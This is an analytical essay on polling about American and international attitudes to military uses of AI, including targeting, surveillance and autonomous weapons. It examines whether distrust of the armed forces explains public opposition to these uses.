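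People who backed the companies' right to refuse did not necessarily trust them. When ITIF's pollsters asked people whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% AI companies and 14% the military. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many people apparently wanted somebody to restrain the government and accepted a company in that role because it was the one refusing.

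### Differences by party, age and sex

Quinnipiac's March poll gives the fullest breakdown of opinion on particular military uses:

| Group | Selecting targets: support | Selecting targets: oppose | Surveillance for security: support | Surveillance for security: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 56% | 27% | 61% | 23% |
| Independents | 36% | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Democrats | 20% | 72% | 30% | 60% |
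| Men | 42% | 48% | 51% | 41% |
| Women | 29% | 55% | 39% | 47% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 24% | 69% | 36% | 58% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 27% | 60% | 44% | 49% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 49% | 40% | 53% | 36% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 47% | 32% | 48% | 29% |
| Four-year degree | 36% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| No four-year degree | 35% | 50% | 45% | 44% |

Party made the largest difference. Republicans were nearly three times as likely as Democrats to support using AI to select targets. But the parties agreed that a human should make the final decision to use lethal force, and 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favoured the treaty in the Program for Public Consultation's survey. They seem to disagree about how much the present military should use AI, but to agree on a limit for any military. All of these 2025 and 2026 polls took place under a Republican president, so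 they can't show whether Democrats would be more willing to let a Democratic administration use AI to choose targets.

Young adults were the most opposed to military use of AI, although they did not seem especially afraid of the technology. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35% of the youngest generation were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers. In a July survey by YouGov (2026), 22% of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, twice the share of all adults. Fear of AI therefore poorly explains why they were so much less willing than their grandparents to let the military use it.

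Age differences in confidence in the armed forces fit the pattern better. In the Reagan survey of late 2025, 36% of adults under 30 had a great deal of confidence in the military, compared with 60% of those aged 65 and over. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) found that the figure for all adults had since fallen to its lowest level in the series. But young Americans are also more likely to be Democrats, and comparing age groups cannot show that the people who distrust the military are the ones who oppose its use of AI.

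Women were less supportive than men in every poll that reported the difference. According to Axios, 42% of men and 32% of women told Gallup that AI would be good for national security. Women were also more worried about AI in general, with 44% very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 32% of men. Unlike with the young, this broader wariness could explain some of the difference.

Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to support AI target selection (36% and 35%) and military surveillance (46% and 45%). Joyner and Bernius had inferred Silicon Valley's coolness towards the Pentagon partly from the fact that its engineers are graduates, but a degree alone is unlikely to explain why some engineers object.

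### Sponsors and undecided respondents

Several of these polls had sponsors with an interest in the subject. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded SCSP to help America compete in technology, especially with China. The advisory board of the 2026 Reagan survey includes a senior counsellor at Palantir and the head of the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents arms makers. ITIF receives money from technology companies. ARI supports limits on military AI. Its *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) mentions that ARI's vice president of policy had signed the former officials' letter to Congress about Anthropic.

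A sponsor can shape a poll's results through its choice of questions, without falsifying anything. The Reagan Foundation told respondents that military experts saw an advantage in AI, and did not mention any expert who disagreed. ARI told its respondents that "some experts warn" of unprecedented government surveillance, and then asked how concerned they were. In each case the expert opinion favoured the sponsor's side. The Program for Public Consultation's method is better, because specialists from both sides reviewed the arguments, but few people outside a survey hear a balanced briefing before forming an opinion.

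Support for military spending can depend on the question asked. The 2026 Reagan survey found a majority for higher defence spending, even after people heard how it compared with other federal priorities. In July, YouGov had found that 55% opposed an increase from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion and 30% favoured it. Some people may have changed their minds between July and the Reagan survey in November, but a large, specific sum is also easier to oppose than "higher" spending.

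Many respondents were undecided, which is another reason for caution. In ARI's poll, between 12% and 31% were not sure, depending on the question. In ITIF's, 30% were unsure about supply-chain risk designations, a legal device that most Americans had presumably never encountered before that week. Undecided respondents might move quickly in either direction after a scandal or a successful operation, so a ten-point lead on these questions is weaker evidence of settled opinion than the same lead on abortion would be.

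### Whether "hostility" is the right word

Americans are not hostile to military AI that analyses information. In Gallup's poll, 41% expected AI to improve the detection of military threats and 38% expected it to improve intelligence. Vigers and Lall report that fewer people expected AI to make either worse, and that more people expected it to make the use of weapons safer and more efficient than expected the opposite. Opinion was more evenly split on whether AI would improve strategy or the selection of personnel. Between 20% and 32% did not know, depending on the area, so the public was mildly hopeful at most.

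Missile defence is also popular, at least when the question doesn't mention software. In the 2025 Reagan survey, 68% supported a major increase in spending on Golden Dome, a planned shield against long-range missiles, and 26% opposed it. The question didn't mention AI or Parnas's doubts about the computing for an earlier shield, so it mostly measured how much people liked the idea of being protected.

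Opinion on surveillance depends on who is being watched. Quinnipiac's respondents split evenly over the military's use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes", which could mean watching foreign armies or people in the United States. When ARI asked about continuous tracking of American citizens' communications and movements, 62% said the government should not be allowed to do it and 24% said it should. "Hostility" fairly describes opinion on domestic mass surveillance, but not on military surveillance in general.

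Opposition to using AI to choose targets is clear but not overwhelming, and most Republicans support this use. The word "hostile" describes the views of Democrats and young people on this issue much better than those of the country as a whole. The questions did not mention human approval, so the results do not reliably show what people think of software that suggests targets to an officer.

The public is most clearly hostile to weapons that kill without a person's approval. Large majorities reject them, though most Americans still want their country to study the technology, and about half would build autonomous weapons if a rival did so first. Hostility to these weapons is different from hostility to the armed forces. In late 2025, the Reagan Foundation found that 69% of Trump's voters and 33% of Kamala Harris's had a great deal of confidence in the military. Yet a few months later, Republicans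 were just as likely as Democrats to insist that a person make the final decision to kill.

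## Does distrust of the military explain opposition to military AI?

Most Americans still have confidence in their armed forces, but fewer do than in 2018. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, 61% had a great deal (35%) or quite a lot (26%) of confidence in the military, 22% had some, and 16% had very little or none. Of the 17 institutions listed, only small business ranked higher.

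The Reagan survey, which counts only answers of "a great deal", shows a much larger fall, from 70% in 2018 to 41% in late 2026 (Seck, 2026, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*).

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, June (a great deal or quite a lot) | 74% | 73% | 72% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
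| Reagan, autumn (a great deal) | 70% | 63% | – | 45% | 48% | 46% | 51% | 49% | 41% |

Gallup's figure has hardly moved since 2023, while the Reagan figure dropped 8 points in the past year. Gallup's latest poll came about five months before the Reagan survey, so it can't confirm that drop.

Much of the earlier decline came from Republicans. The Reagan Foundation found that 87% of them had a great deal of confidence in the military in 2018, 70% in February 2021 and 53% that November, after the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The figure fell to 48% in 2023 and had recovered to 67% by late 2025. People who lost confidence under Joe Biden and regained some of it under Donald Trump were unlikely to be acting on cynicism left over from Vietnam.

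In June 2026, 88% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats told Gallup they were confident in the military, a gap of 46 points. Ten years earlier, under Barack Obama, the gap was 17 points.

### The comparison with 1966

Harris found in 1966 that 61% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the people running the military. Depending on which later figure one sets beside it, confidence has either held steady for sixty years or fallen by more than two-fifths:

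| Poll | Whom or what people rated | Answers counted | Result | Compared with 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, June 2026 | The military | A great deal, quite a lot | 61% | No change |
| GSS, 2012 | The people running the military | A great deal | 55% | 6 points lower |
| Reagan, late 2026 | The military | A great deal | 41% | 20 points lower |
| Gallup, June 2026 | The military | A great deal | 35% | 26 points lower |

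Gallup's results are not directly comparable with Harris's. Harris offered three answers, so a fairly confident person had to choose between "a great deal" and "only some", whereas Gallup also offers "quite a lot". Adding Gallup's top two answers therefore probably overstates confidence in 2026 relative to Harris's results, and counting only the top one understates it.

The General Social Survey, which copied Harris's question, is the only fair match. The last GSS figure that Smith and Son report is 55% for 2012, close to Harris's 57% for 2011. Gallup's figure has since fallen from 75% to 61%. If the GSS figure had fallen by the same 14 points, it would now be about 41%, or about 45% if it had fallen in the same proportion.

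This rough projection suggests that confidence in military leaders is now well below its 1966 level but well above the 27% that Harris found in 1971. The shortfall appears to be recent, since Harris's figure had almost returned to its 1966 level by 2011.

### Confidence in other countries

Outside the United States, confidence in the armed forces is generally high. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reviews two decades of surveys in more than 140 countries. In the median country, 72% of adults now have confidence in the military, a higher share than 20 years ago and higher than for courts, banks, elections or the national government. The 72% is not comparable with the American 61%, because respondents to the world survey say only whether or not they have confidence.

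Fear of speaking freely may inflate reported confidence in the military in autocracies, which make up 45% of the countries in the 2025 survey. But it can't fully explain the result, since median confidence was at least 70% in liberal democracies too. Gallup names the United States, Britain and France as exceptions to the worldwide pattern, though this refers to institutions in general.

Widespread opposition to autonomous weapons doesn't require widespread distrust of the military. Confidence in armies is high, yet most respondents in the 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries opposed using these weapons in war. That survey and the one measuring confidence in armies covered different countries and different people, so they can't show whether the people who trusted armies also opposed the weapons.

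### Testing the claim

If cynicism about the armed forces explains opposition to military AI, four things should be true:

- Opposition should rise as confidence in the military falls.
- It should be strongest among the people with the least confidence.
- It should not soften when a rival arms, because a Chinese weapon gives a cynic no reason to think better of the Pentagon.
- It should extend to uses that kill nobody, since a cynic expects the military to misuse those too.

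There is very little evidence on change over time. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) reports answers to one question about military AI from both 2023 and 2025. Support for more AI in military systems rose by 7 points between those years, and the share of people with a great deal of confidence in the military rose by 3. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if distrust of the military explained opposition to military AI. But the rise in confidence is barely larger than sampling error, and with only two readings, both measures could easily have risen together by chance.

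The history of the protests fits the claim less well. Google's staff objected to Project Maven in the spring of 2018, when public confidence in the military was 74% on Gallup's measure. Over the next five years, confidence fell by 14 points and technology companies went back to defence work. If distrust explained the opposition, the fall in confidence should have made that return harder. This is weak evidence, because engineers' views may differ from the public's and those engineers had also lost bargaining power.

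To learn whether people with the least confidence in the military are the most opposed to military AI, researchers need answers to both questions from the same people. The Reagan Institute collected these in 2025, when it asked all 2,507 of its respondents about confidence in the military and roughly half of them about military AI. Its published charts report the two sets of answers separately, but anyone with the individual responses could quickly compare them. The result would be more informative than all the indirect evidence that follows.

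For now, researchers can only compare groups. This table compares Gallup's figures for June 2026 with Quinnipiac's for March. The youngest group is people aged 18 to 34 in Gallup's poll and people born from 1997 to 2008 in Quinnipiac's. The older group is people aged 55 and over in Gallup's poll and baby boomers in Quinnipiac's.

| Group | Confident in the military | Oppose using AI to select targets |
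|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 88% | 27% |
| Independents | 61% | 56% |
| Democrats | 42% | 72% |
| Men | 70% | 48% |
| Women | 53% | 55% |
| Older adults | 72% | 40% |
| Young adults | 45% | 69% |

In each comparison, the group with less confidence in the military is more opposed to its use of AI. This is the best polling evidence for the cynicism claim, although the Democrats who distrust the military may not be the same ones who object to its use of AI. The pattern also disappears when people are asked who should make the final decision to kill, because the parties agree on that.

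Low confidence is also too rare to account for most of the opposition. Only 16% of Americans have very little or no confidence in the military, whereas 51% oppose using AI to select targets. Even if that entire 16% objected, at least 35% of Americans would oppose this use while having some confidence or more. Similarly, 61% have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence and 79% want a person to make the final decision, so at least 40% hold both views. These calculations assume that the polls represent the same public and that opinion did not shift much between February and June.

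However, a cynic might still tell Gallup that he has "some" confidence in the military. Research!America's *How much confidence do you have in each of the following* is a closer measure of cynicism because it asks about confidence in military leaders "to act in your best interest". In 2025, 33% had a great deal, 39% a fair amount, and 25% not too much or none. If that 25% are the cynics, at least 26% of Americans oppose AI target selection for some other reason. Cynicism had also been shrinking by this measure, as the share with no confidence at all fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2025.

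The effect of a rival is hard to interpret. Some people came to support autonomous weapons when Gallup's question supposed that other countries had developed them first, and distrust of the military was probably not why they had objected. But 32% remained opposed, at least twice the share of people with very little confidence in the military, so that group could include all of them. Some people who distrust the Pentagon might also have switched to support out of fear, if they distrusted the Chinese army more.

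### Six uses in nine countries

The best evidence on uses that kill nobody comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch. For Jungherr and colleagues, Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The averages were:

| Country | Finding supply routes | Evacuation routes | Drones that disrupt communications | Finding air-strike targets | Suggesting attacks | Fully autonomous weapon |
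|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
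| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not the 3.5 given in the paper. Only one of the 54 averages, the British rating of the fully autonomous weapon, is below 4. In every country, that weapon was rated lowest, and the three non-lethal uses together scored higher than the three lethal ones. The gap was small in China and Taiwan and larger in Europe.

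These ratings look much more favorable than the American polls, in which most people opposed AI-controlled weapons. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because the autonomous weapon here is a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. Americans also agreed strongly, at 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Many must have endorsed that rule and still found the autonomous weapon fairly appropriate, so their answers may not reflect settled views.

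Respondents could also say that they could not judge, and 28.5% in France did so for all six uses, compared with under 7% in China. People with a strong principled objection were more likely to give no ratings, so the averages probably overstate support a little. Jungherr and colleagues treat comparisons between countries as approximate. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

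They tested three explanations for that disagreement. People might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, by its benefits and risks to society. They might think of killer robots and reject the whole category on principle. Or they might see it as military power, in which case hawks should like it and doves should not. The table shows how much support differs, on the 7-point scale, between people who are one standard deviation apart on one measure but alike on the others.

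| Measure | All six uses | Non-lethal uses | Lethal uses | Fully autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in AI's benefits | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Belief in AI's risks | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Principled objection to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
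| Trust in major powers | −0.03 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.11 |

Belief in AI's benefits is the strongest predictor of support, nearly three times as strong as hawkishness, which comes second. Principled objection makes no detectable difference when the six uses are taken together. It does affect support for the fully autonomous weapon, but belief in benefits has about four times the effect there.

The result for AI's risks surprised the researchers, who had expected worried people to be less supportive. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before an enemy does, or that people who pay attention to AI see both its promise and its dangers. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost any statement, which would make belief in risks, belief in benefits and support for military AI rise together. That habit would also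 hide part of the effect of principled objection.

Hawkishness is the factor in the table most relevant to the cynicism claim. It matters as much for non-lethal uses as for lethal ones, so doves are less supportive than hawks even of software that recommends evacuation routes. Their doubts are therefore partly about the military and not just about killing by machine, which fits the claim. But doves doubt that force is legitimate, which is different from expecting generals to lie. Average support for every non-lethal use was also above the midpoint in all nine countries, so none of these publics rejects military AI entirely. The engineers who gave the US military low trust scores also leaned towards supporting work on its logistics.

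### Why the study can't settle the question

Jungherr and colleagues asked how much people trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world, but not how much they trusted their own armed forces. For Americans, the question about the United States is a fairly close substitute, though it covers diplomats and presidents as well as soldiers. Each extra point of Americans' trust in their country was associated with 0.06 points more support for military AI, a difference of about a third of a point between the least and most trusting. Across all nine countries, the equivalent difference for belief in AI's benefits was 2.7 points. Among Chinese respondents, trust in China made no detectable difference to support.

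That comparison may understate the importance of distrust. The estimates hold other views constant, including hawkishness and belief in AI's benefits. If distrust of the state makes people more dovish or more doubtful about AI, the estimated effects of those views include part of the effect of distrust. The measure of AI's benefits includes a statement that AI will help governments plan and manage crises, which people who deeply distrust officials would reject regardless of their view of the technology.

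The direction of influence is uncertain too. A person who admires what AI did for Ukraine's army may conclude that AI is good for society, rather than the other way around. Together, the measures account for only 38% of the variation in support across the six uses, and 25% for the autonomous weapon. Some of the remaining variation comes from careless answering, but distrust of the armed forces could also contribute.

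An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could describe the same system to everybody but randomly vary whether they say the army, a civilian rescue agency or United Nations peacekeepers would run it. Opposition that comes from distrust of the army should be much weaker when another organization is in charge, while opposition on principle should stay the same.

### Distrust of AI, the government and surveillance

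Americans are uneasy about AI in general. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that people want to slow AI's development but not stop it. They also distrust the companies that build it. The share with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% to 41% in one year, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. That is more than twice the share with as little confidence in the military. Americans who dislike the idea of a technology company's model choosing targets are therefore more likely to distrust the company than the army.

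The nine-country results suggest that seeing little good in AI contributes more to opposition to military AI than fearing AI does. If so, a campaign about the dangers of AI might reduce support for military AI only a little, while a useful medical chatbot might increase it a lot. However, general views of AI do not explain the gap between the parties well. Democrats were 45 points more likely than Republicans to oppose AI target selection, and their feelings about technology would have to differ enormously to produce a gap that large.

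Which party is in government explains the party gap better. The Reagan Foundation found that between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a great deal of confidence in the military fell by 17 points among Kamala Harris's voters and rose by 13 among Donald Trump's. Most service members were the same in both years. Gallup also reports party gaps for civilian institutions, including 45 points for the police and 40 for the Supreme Court, and concludes that Americans' confidence now varies with who holds power.

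Democrats often object to particular orders given to the military. In the 2025 Reagan survey, 28% of them approved of sending the National Guard to help local police with violent crime and major disturbances, compared with 85% of Republicans. The Institute for Global Affairs' *The New View on American Defense* describes support for the Trump administration's use of the military as thin and mostly Republican. It also finds majorities in favour of Congress's authority over war, a view people can hold without disliking the soldiers who fight.

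The Reagan survey provides a test of whether opinion depends on the government in office, because it asked about AI in military systems in 2023, under Biden, and again in 2025, under Trump. If it does, support should have risen among Republicans and fallen among Democrats. If Democrats were just as doubtful under Biden as under Trump, that explanation is weaker, and a lasting distrust of the military becomes more plausible.

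Objections to surveillance overlap with distrust of the government, since people who fear tracking usually fear what officials would do with the records. But most Americans in the ARI poll opposed continuous government tracking of citizens, and far fewer Americans distrust the armed forces. Many opponents of tracking must be objecting to a power they would not want any agency to have. This objection explains part of the public's sympathy with Anthropic but none of the opposition to autonomous weapons.

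### The best case for cynicism

Survey questions about confidence in the military may not measure the most important kind of cynicism here, which is disbelief in official statements. The 2013 polls about Afghanistan suggest that people may admire soldiers and still disbelieve what officials say. Outsiders can't watch the officer at the screen, so they must rely on official statements that a human controls an AI system. A person's objection may therefore begin with the machine, and cynicism may then determine whether any promise about the machine can satisfy them.

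Doubts about the military's motives also seem to be growing. In 2025, 54% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the military's ability to keep the country safe, but only 38% in its ability to act in a professional and nonpolitical manner. The Reagan Foundation reports that fewer people were confident in either ability in the 2026 survey. If people see the military as partisan, they will be harder to persuade that it uses AI only as it says.

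Distrust of the military is most common among the young. Gallup found that 30% of Americans under 35 had very little or no confidence in the military, compared with 8% of those aged 55 and over. In the nine-country study, older people were more supportive of military AI than younger people with the same views of AI, force and the world. Something else about age must matter, and distrust of the armed forces is a reasonable guess.

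Still, the military was the second most trusted institution among these under-35s, after small business. By comparison, 57% had very little or no confidence in large technology companies, and 67% had very little or none in the presidency.

Even if only a minority of young engineers refuse defence work, recruitment can become harder. If 30% refused, companies could hire from the rest, as Dow did during the napalm protests, but they would have most difficulty in specialities where only a few hundred people have the right skills. The refusals would also be hard to measure, because people who avoid defence employers never sign staff petitions at those companies or answer surveys of their staff. Some of the AI professionals in Aiken's survey did say that concerns about the Pentagon had influenced where they worked.

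The armed forces face a similar difficulty in recruiting, though it was easing before the war with Iran. In 2025, 27% of Americans told the Reagan Institute that they would discourage a close friend or relative from joining, down from 33% in 2023, and 59% said they would encourage it. A parent may discourage a child out of fear for their safety rather than distrust of the military.

Young Americans' distrust of the military may fade, as the baby boomers' did over decades. But the armed forces and the AI companies have to recruit people who are young now.
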